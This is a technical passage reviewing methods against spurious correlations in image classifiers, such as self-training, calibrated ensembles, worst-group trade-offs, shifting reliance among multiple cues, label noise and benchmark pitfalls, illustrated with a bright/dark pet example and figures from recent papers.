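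Removing one cue can also increase reliance on another. In another CelebA test, the model first received labels for both hair colour and earrings, and then only for earrings. The researchers counted a photograph as robustly correct if the model was right whichever value the earrings label had. Without the hair colour labels, accuracy fell from 83.9% to 83.5% and robust accuracy from 68.5% to 66.7%. The gap between the two, which measures reliance on the earrings label, grew from 15.4 to 16.8 points. The effect is small, but accuracy for the worst group, people with only the earrings attribute, also fell from 37.0% to 33.3%.

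In the linear model, removing one cue can increase reliance on another. When two cues agree in the training data, the smallest weights that fit the data are spread across both. In Khani and Liang's example, each cue has a weight of 2/3, and removing one raises the other's weight to 1. A developer who removes fur colour should therefore test again for reliance on the background.

### Self-training

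The last column of the table shows the remedy that Khani and Liang propose:

1. Train the full model on the labelled images, with the cue.
2. Use it to predict the classes of a large number of unlabelled images, 50,000 in this case.
3. Train the core model, without the cue, on the labelled images and on these predictions.

The extra images cover directions that the 1,000 labelled ones missed, and the full model's predictions provide estimates for those directions. In the linear setting, the final model makes exactly the same predictions as the full model without taking the cue as an input. On CelebA, it recovered 0.7 of the lost point and kept nearly all the gain in the smallest group. The result for the smallest group is better than the theory predicts, because a model that only copied the full one would also have copied its 33.3% there.

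On the digit pairs, self-training restored overall accuracy to 92.7%, but accuracy on unequal pairs fell back from 64.1% to 56.7%. The method also needs the cue's value for every labelled and unlabelled image, so it can't be used when the cue is unknown.

### Keeping the cue where it still predicts

If the first cost is the main concern, a developer can keep the cue and change how much it counts. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, argue that a "spurious" cue can be useful prior information when an image is ambiguous. They train a network to predict the group, meaning the class and the cue together, and then correct its output for the mix in the new data:

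```
p_new(group | image)  ∝  p_train(group | image) × (share of group in new data / share in training)
```

In the running example, the trained network might give a blurred picture of a bright animal a 90% probability of "bright dog" and a 10% probability of "bright cat". If the new data have the same mix as the training data, the probability of dog stays at 90%. If all four groups are equally common, it falls to 32%, because most of the 90% came from brightness. If the correlation is reversed, so that 95% of bright animals are cats, it falls to about 2%.

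The program can estimate the mix of groups in the new images without labels. It first calibrates the network, so that predictions made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Then, starting with each group's share of the training images, it computes the group probabilities of every new image, averages them to get new shares, and repeats this until the shares settle.

Sun and colleagues varied the link between cue and class in the test data for Colored MNIST and CheXpert chest X-rays. Models with standard training got steadily worse as the link moved away from its training value, while the performance of methods that ignore the cue stayed level. Models adapted to the link in the test data did better than those methods, and their performance followed a U-shaped curve. The cue is most informative when the link is strong in either direction, so a classifier adapted to a reversed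 link can still use the cue.

The correction requires bias labels in training and a batch of images from the new source. It also assumes that images within each group look the same in the training data and the new source, which may not be true if the new source uses a different camera or scanner. If the cue is a patient's race or sex, using it may be unacceptable even if it raises accuracy.

A simpler approach needs no data from the new source. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, calibrate a standard and a robust model on ordinary validation images and average their probabilities. Calibration matters because an overconfident model would otherwise dominate the average. These are their mean results on eleven data sets with natural shifts, such as a change of country or image style:

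| Model | Same source as training | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Calibrated average of both | 90.3% | 74.5% |

The average beats both models in both columns. Averaging works when the cue is missing or weaker in the new data, because the standard model's probabilities are then close to even and the robust model's prediction determines the answer. When the cue points to the wrong class, the standard model can give that class a high probability, and the combined accuracy falls between those of the two models. For example, if the standard model gives "dog" 5% for a picture of a dark dog and the robust model gives it 80%, the average is 42.5% and the answer is "cat". For a brightness cue, the method therefore suits new pictures of medium-bright animals better than a test set made up mostly of dark dogs.

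### Average against worst-group accuracy

Most recent studies report both average and worst-group accuracy, which shows part of the trade-off. The next table shows the scores listed by Li and colleagues minus those of standard training, in percentage points, so a negative number is a loss. The Evidential Alignment method uses a model's uncertainty to find its biases.

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
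|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT (2021) | −4.0 | +14.1 | −7.6 | +33.9 |
| ShortcutProbe (2025) | −2.3 | +18.2 | −4.2 | +36.2 |
| NSF (2025) | −1.7 | +18.5 | −6.9 | +37.1 |
| Evidential Alignment | −2.2 | +19.6 | −3.3 | +37.2 |
| CHORD (2026) | −1.8 | +20.5 | −4.8 | +41.9 |
| Group DRO, with bias labels | −3.8 | +18.8 | −2.7 | +41.7 |

The newer label-free methods all have higher worst-group accuracy than JTT and lose less average accuracy. None of them is clearly best on CelebA, where CHORD has the highest worst-group accuracy but Evidential Alignment loses less average accuracy. Group DRO almost matches CHORD's worst-group accuracy there and loses about half as much average accuracy.

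The losses are smaller than the gains but affect far more images. Blond men, the group on which standard training does worst, make up only 0.9% of the CelebA test set. A gain of 42 points for them adds only 0.4 points to the average, so CHORD must have lost about 5 points on the other images. The two effects would cancel out if blond men made up around 11% of the images.

Debiasing lowers average accuracy more on CheXpert. CHORD lost 8.2 points on average and gained 40.2 in the worst group, while JTT, as reported in *Let Samples Speak*, lost 14.6 and gained 29.2. The loss can also outweigh the gain when there is little bias to remove. On CelebA, with gender as the task and blond hair as the cue, NSF lost 2.8 points on average, more than its worst group gained, while CHORD lost 0.9.

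Debiasing sometimes raises both worst-group and average accuracy. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) trained networks on a version of Waterbirds with no conflicting images. LfF raised worst-group accuracy from 46.4% to 61.5% and average accuracy from 74.8% to 80.6%. The low average for standard training suggests that a large share of the test images were conflicting, which would put the test set below the break-even point. On a vision transformer, CHORD raised the Waterbirds average from 92.9% to 96.6% and also raised worst-group accuracy, so both measures can also rise when the starting network is weak.

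Average accuracies from different papers are comparable only if they refer to the same mix of images. Figures copied from other papers can also be unreliable. *SAGE* (2026) lists JTT's average accuracy on CelebA as 88.0% both with and without bias labels for validation, although worst-group accuracy differs by about 40 points. The average without bias labels is doubtful, because choosing settings by average accuracy is unlikely to produce a model whose average is almost eight points below that of standard training.

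A single pair of scores also doesn't show that one trained network can reach many trade-offs between average and worst-group accuracy. *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* varies its class-specific factors and plots the two accuracies against each other. The developer picks a point on this curve using validation data and applies the same factors to the test images. A method with higher worst-group accuracy and a lower average than standard training may therefore have reached a trade-off that standard training could also reach with scaling. It has an advantage only if it does better on one measure when the other is equal.

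### Choosing for an expected shift

For a brightness cue, a developer can compare two classifiers on a labelled held-out set as follows:

1. Measure both classifiers' accuracy in every group and compute the break-even share s*.
2. Label a small sample of images from the place of use, compute their brightness and count how many are aligned.
3. If the mix is likely to vary, compare the average expected share with s* for overall accuracy, and the lowest plausible share for the worst case. The average is enough for the first purpose because accuracy changes in a straight line with s.
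4. Decide whether all errors matter equally.

The last step can outweigh the others. If an error on a conflicting image does k times as much harm as one on an aligned image, the tie moves to

```
s* = k·G / (k·G + L)
```

In the example with 30 points gained and 4 lost, the debiased classifier is the better choice for data with 95% aligned images once k exceeds about 2.5. A missed cancer in a patient photographed beside a colour chart could easily justify a k that high. For LfF to be the better choice on the most biased Colored MNIST, k would have to exceed 200 if the data had the same mix of aligned and conflicting images as the training set. In that case, the developer would do better to collect more conflicting images, which would reduce the loss in accuracy.

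If the link between brightness and class is likely to weaken but not reverse, averaging a standard and a debiased classifier is worth testing first. If the link may reverse, the debiased classifier is safer on its own, unless the developer can estimate the new mix of brightness and class and correct for it.

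## Where the methods break down on realistic data

Most tests of label-free methods use data sets in which every image has the cue and the cue nearly always matches the class. In data sets of ordinary photographs, the cue may be weak or rare, several cues may occur together, and some class labels may be wrong.

### A weak or rare cue

*Rethinking Debiasing* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024; earlier titled *Towards Real-world Debiasing*) describes a bias with two numbers. *Magnitude* measures how much the class mix among images with one cue value, such as "bright", differs from the class mix in the whole data set. *Prevalence* is the share of images whose cue value has a magnitude above some threshold.

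```
magnitude(a) = Σ over classes of  P(class) · ln( P(class) / P(class | cue = a) )
prevalence   = Σ P(cue = a)  over all values a with magnitude(a) > threshold
```

In the running example, "bright" and "dark" both have a magnitude of 0.83, so the prevalence is 100%. Now suppose only white fur is strongly linked to a class: 2,000 of the 10,000 animals are white, and 1,900 of those are dogs. White fur also has a magnitude of 0.83, but the other 8,000 animals are 39% dogs and 61% cats, which gives a magnitude of 0.03. With a threshold of 0.1, the prevalence is 20%.

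Using that threshold, Kuang and colleagues found a prevalence of 8% for the link between men and skateboards in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, 15% for the link between race and predicted risk in COMPAS, a table of criminal risk scores, and 100% for the usual benchmarks. They also prove that both values of a two-valued cue can be strongly biased only if the cue values are about as common as the matching classes. That condition seldom holds by chance, but their evidence from real images is thin, and they acknowledge that CelebA resembles the benchmarks. By their formula, the skin photographs with coloured patches fall in between, because every image with a patch is benign, which makes the magnitude for "patch" infinite, but only 41% of the images have one.

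The tests varied the link between cue and class in coloured digits and corrupted photographs. The table gives accuracy on balanced test images. "All values, 98%" means each of the ten colours or corruptions goes with its own class 98% of the time. DiD is a remedy explained below.

| Data and method | All values, 98% | All values, 50% | One value, 98% | No link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, standard training | 53.4% | 91.7% | 89.8% | 94.1% |
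| Digits, LfF | 64.6% | 69.7% | 63.3% | 70.2% |
| Digits, LfF with DiD | 68.0% | 91.1% | 89.1% | 93.2% |
| Photographs, standard training | 35.4% | 64.3% | 65.1% | 67.9% |
| Photographs, LfF | 39.0% | 55.4% | 54.1% | 52.0% |
| Photographs, LfF with DiD | 41.5% | 62.7% | 63.0% | 57.3% |

On the digits, LfF gains 11 points under the strong bias and loses 22 to 27 points in the other columns. Kuang and colleagues describe the second column as low in prevalence, but its colour cue is weak rather than rare. Each colour there has a magnitude of 0.37, so the prevalence would be 100% at a threshold of 0.1. The third column tests a rare cue.

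One possible explanation for the drop in performance is the presence of *bias-neutral* images, whose cue value isn't linked to any class. When most images are neutral, the biased network has to learn shape to classify them. Its loss on these images then falls, so Learning from Failure (LfF) gives them little weight, and the final network learns little from the images that are most useful for learning shape.

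Debias in Destruction (DiD) cuts the biased network's training images into patches and shuffles them. A shuffled picture of a pale dog is still pale but no longer has the outline of a dog. This suits brightness and colour biases well, but it assumes that shape defines the class. If redness is a symptom, it survives the shuffling, and the method could treat it as a spurious cue.

On the digits with a weak cue or no cue, DiD mostly brings LfF back to the level of standard training. When only one colour is biased, it raises accuracy on conflicting images to 90.6%, compared with 85.2% for standard training. On CelebA, adding DiD to JTT raises worst-group accuracy from 73.1% to 81.6% and average accuracy from 80.5% to 86.9%.

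The size of the accuracy loss also depends on tuning. In *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing*, Lee and colleagues trained on coloured digits with 20% conflicting images and chose the settings with a score that weights accuracy on aligned and conflicting images equally. LfF reached 90.8% and standard training 92.8%, a gap of 2 points, compared with the 25 points that Vandenhirtz and colleagues found at the same percentage. But on face photographs, where the task was to judge age and the spurious cue was gender, LfF still trailed standard training by 12 points (83.6% to 95.5%).

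### Suppressing one cue can strengthen another

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, the car images used in the BAdd and Sebra comparisons, to study images with two cues. The background and the nearby object each match the car in 95% of the training images, independently of each other, so both are wrong in only 0.25%, or about 20 of the 8,000 training images reported in the paper's supplement.

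The table shows how many points each method's accuracy falls below its accuracy on the training mix when one or both cues are wrong. EIIL is the older method that infers environments from a network's predictions.

| Method | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| JTT, first network trained for 1 epoch | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT, first network trained for 2 epochs | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
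| EIIL, 1 epoch | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
| EIIL, 2 epochs | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Training the first network for one more epoch changes which cue JTT and EIIL suppress. After one epoch, a standard network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two, both figures were about 71%. The first network's mistakes therefore mainly reflect reliance on the background after one epoch, and less so after two. Group DRO has the same problem when it has labels for only one cue, so bias labels don't help with unlabelled cues.

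Small differences in the table may be due to chance. The test set has only 500 images, about 125 with just the background wrong and 125 with just the object wrong, so the margin of error on the accuracy for each group is around six or seven points. JTT's rise from 11.2 to 13.3 is well within that margin, but EIIL's rise to 24.7 is not.

Khani and Liang had already seen reliance shift from one cue to another in small networks. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) derives a rule for when this shift causes errors. In a simple linear model, shape and each cue have a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is how often that property alone gives the right class. The classifier is right if shape and the cues that point to the right class have a larger total weight than the cues that point to the wrong class.

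Suppose shape is right 92% of the time, an outdoor background 95% and pale fur 82%. Their weights are about 2.4, 2.9 and 1.5.

| Dog | Neither cue removed | Brightness removed | Background removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pale, indoors | 2.4 + 1.5 − 2.9 = 1.0 | 2.4 − 2.9 = −0.5 | 2.4 + 1.5 = 3.9 |
| Dark, outdoors | 2.4 − 1.5 + 2.9 = 3.8 | 2.4 + 2.9 = 5.3 | 2.4 − 1.5 = 0.9 |
| Dark, indoors | 2.4 − 1.5 − 2.9 = −2.0 | 2.4 − 2.9 = −0.5 | 2.4 − 1.5 = 0.9 |

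Removing brightness makes the classifier misclassify pale dogs indoors, because the brightness of their fur had offset the misleading background. Removing the background instead makes it classify all three correctly, even though it still uses brightness. In this model, removing a cue never makes the worst group worse, and it is enough to remove cues until shape outweighs the rest. It therefore makes sense to start with the strongest cue, though that isn't always the one the developer suspects. *MiMu* (2025), for instance, found that networks relied more on backgrounds than on watermarks.

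Alavi tested the rule on small pictures of cats and dogs with four cues, one of them a colour tint, each matching the class 95% of the time. Standard training scored 99.2% on the training mix and 0% in the worst group. Randomising all four cues raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from shape alone. But randomising a cue that helped the classifier on a group, while another cue still misled it, lowered accuracy on that group by 32.7 points on average. With bias labels for tuning or training, JTT scored 0.2% in the worst group, group DRO 34.4% and DFR 43.6%.

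The effect was smaller with bird photographs and a pretrained network. On images where only the watermark was misleading, randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising both cues raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 98.2%. Alavi is the sole author and used AI assistants to develop the theory, write the code and interpret the results, so independent replication would be valuable.

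Both papers propose remedies that edit the images. Last Layer Ensemble, by Li, Evtimov and colleagues, trains a separate last layer for each type of edit, such as swapped backgrounds. Another small classifier estimates which type a new picture resembles and weights the layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, the method cut the three losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. However, it requires the developer to know every type of cue.

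Alavi's method looks for cues in the network's mistakes. Its worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 94.1% with exact edits but only 72.0% with edits from a generative model. On CelebA, the method with generated edits scored slightly below standard training (42.8% against 44.8%), so finding a cue helps little if the program can't edit it reliably.

### Mislabelled images look like bias-conflicting ones

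Suppose 1% of the class labels in the running example are wrong at random, affecting about 95 bias-aligned images and 5 conflicting ones. A bright dog labelled "cat" contradicts the brightness rule just as a real bright cat does, so the 95 join the images the rule gets wrong. The 5 are no longer among those errors, because a dark dog labelled "cat" agrees with the rule. The list of errors then has about 590 images, 16% of them mislabelled.

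With ρ for the share of aligned images and ε for the share of wrong labels, the mislabelled share of the list is

```
ρ·ε / ( ρ·ε + (1 − ρ)·(1 − ε) )
```

If 99.5% of images are bias-aligned, 1% of labels are wrong, and a biased classifier's error list contains every bias-conflicting and mislabelled image, about 67% of the list is mislabelled. This share rises as bias-conflicting images become rarer, so error lists are least reliable when the bias is strongest.

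If every listed image has a weight of 20, bright dogs mislabelled "cat" make up 17% of the total weight on bright dogs, up from 1%. LfF is partly protected once its debiased network has learned shape, because both networks then have a high loss on a bright dog labelled "cat", and the image's weight is near ½ rather than 1. This protection disappears if the debiased network memorises the wrong label. Focal weights don't have this protection because they depend only on the biased network.

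Li and colleagues, who proposed CHORD, warn that errors, losses and gradients can fail to distinguish bias from label noise or hard images. CHORD's test should help with wrong labels, because removing brightness would move a bright image of a dog labelled "cat" to the neutral point for dogs, away from its labelled class, and CHORD would reject it.

The closest measurements come from Alavi, who pasted birds of the other class into training photographs without changing the labels. When training randomised the background but left the watermark as a cue, mislabelling 5% of the images this way lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%, and to 47.2% if the network trained until it fitted every image. When training randomised both the background and the watermark, mislabelling 10% of the images lowered it from 98.2% to 85.9%.

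Alavi's theory also predicts this difference. With one cue left, the largest tolerable share of such images is

```
tolerance = (p_shape − p_cue) / (2·p_shape − 1)
```

If shape predicts the class correctly 92% of the time and brightness does so 82% of the time, the tolerance is 12%. With no cues left, it is 50%. These limits assume that the classes are equally common. The classes in the bird photographs were not, so the original predictions of 10% and 50% were too high. A corrected formula gave 3% and 21%.

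Pasted birds are more harmful than random label errors because the remaining cue usually matches the wrong label. In pet photographs, this would be like labelling dark dogs "cat", whereas most random errors in the running example label bright dogs "cat". The experiment also doesn't test LfF or JTT with wrong labels, so it doesn't show how much accuracy they would lose in the running example.

The simplest safeguard is to look at a random sample of the heavily weighted images. In the running example, about 8 of every 50 would have wrong labels. If a sample of 50 contains no wrong labels, the share among all the heavily weighted images is probably below 6%.

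### Benchmarks can hide these failures

Lee and colleagues criticise three habits in debiasing research. Several papers, including the one that introduced LfF, don't report how they chose settings and stopping times. The usual tests include at most 5% of images that conflict with the bias, so they miss the drop in performance under milder bias. Researchers also use different data sets and networks, which makes their results hard to compare.

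For choosing settings, they propose the Align-Conflict (AC) score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on aligned images (A) and on conflicting ones (C):

```
AC = 2·A·C / (A + C)
```

Of the two classifiers from the section on settings, the first scored 99% on aligned images and 60% on conflicting ones, and the second scored 95% and 90%. The second has the higher AC score, 92.4% against 74.7%, although the first has the higher ordinary validation accuracy. To compute the AC score, a developer doesn't have to balance the validation set but does have to mark each image in it as aligned or conflicting.

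Choosing models by AC score instead of validation accuracy raised average unbiased accuracy on coloured digits from 32.0% to 41.3% across nine methods, including standard training, when 0.5% of images conflicted with the colour correlation. When 20% did, it made almost no difference. A classifier can also fail on one group without getting a low AC score. Lim and colleagues' pet classifier would score about 71%, despite getting only 22.6% of bright cats right.

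Lee and colleagues also propose a standard set of tests on coloured digits, faces, Waterbirds and BAR, each with several proportions of bias-conflicting images, up to 20%. No method was best in every test. *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (2021) tested seven methods on three benchmarks and found that the methods exploited hidden biases, didn't scale to several biases and were very sensitive to the images used for tuning.

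### From coloured digits to photographs and large encoders

The same comparison shows how far gains on digits carry over to photographs. The table gives unbiased accuracy when 1% of the training images are conflicting, with accuracy on conflicting images in brackets.

| Data | Standard training | LfF | BiasEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 49.9% (44.1%) | 76.2% (74.9%) | 77.9% (76.5%) |
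| Faces | 78.1% (57.3%) | 73.4% (60.7%) | 79.0% (63.1%) |
| Waterbirds | 64.3% (37.9%) | 61.7% (62.2%) | 61.3% (64.7%) |
| BAR | 81.4% (64.8%) | 82.1% (65.4%) | 82.5% (66.1%) |

LfF gains 26 points on coloured digits but less than one point on BAR, and it loses points on faces and Waterbirds. On Waterbirds, it does much better on conflicting images, but its loss on the other images is larger than that gain. Coloured digits are therefore useful for checking that a method can work, but they are a poor guide to how much it will help with photographs.

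Part of the problem on faces is that the biased network is too capable. A ResNet18 biased network classified 74% of conflicting validation images correctly, so its errors gave little information about the cue. Replacing it with a small network of three fully connected layers lowered that figure to 57% and raised LfF's unbiased accuracy from 73.4% to 80.5%, higher than that of standard training.

Large pretrained encoders reduce reliance on some cues but don't eliminate it. Li, Evtimov and colleagues noticed that many ImageNet pictures of cartons have a watermark. When they added a similar one to all the ImageNet validation images, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. A large version of CLIP lost only 4.4 points, but it still recognised cartons more often when the watermark was present. Extra pretraining can also increase reliance on another cue. Changing the background lowered accuracy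 by 10.4 points for a linear classifier on features learned from 3.6 billion images, and by 5.4 points for a network of the same design trained only on ImageNet.

Methods that rely on the model's errors did little to fix this. On an ImageNet network with frozen features, the watermark lowered accuracy by 25.4 points with standard training, 26.2 with LfF and 26.4 with JTT. Last Layer Ensemble, which was given watermarks as a known bias, reduced the drop to 6.2 points. None of these tests used brightness as the cue, and the encoders date from 2023 or earlier, so developers using newer encoders should repeat the brightness audit.

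### Symptoms and checks

| Symptom | Check |
|---|---|
| The debiased network does worse than standard training, even on conflicting images | Compute the cue's magnitude and prevalence to see if it is weak or rare |
| Accuracy rises for dark dogs but falls for pale dogs indoors | Measure accuracy for every combination of brightness and background |
| Heavily weighted images have the usual brightness for their class | Inspect 50 of them for wrong labels, odd poses and blur |
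| The best method changes with the settings or the validation set | Choose settings for every method by the same score, and report accuracy in each group |
| A method works on coloured digits but not on photographs | Measure the biased network's accuracy on conflicting images, and try a smaller network if it is high |
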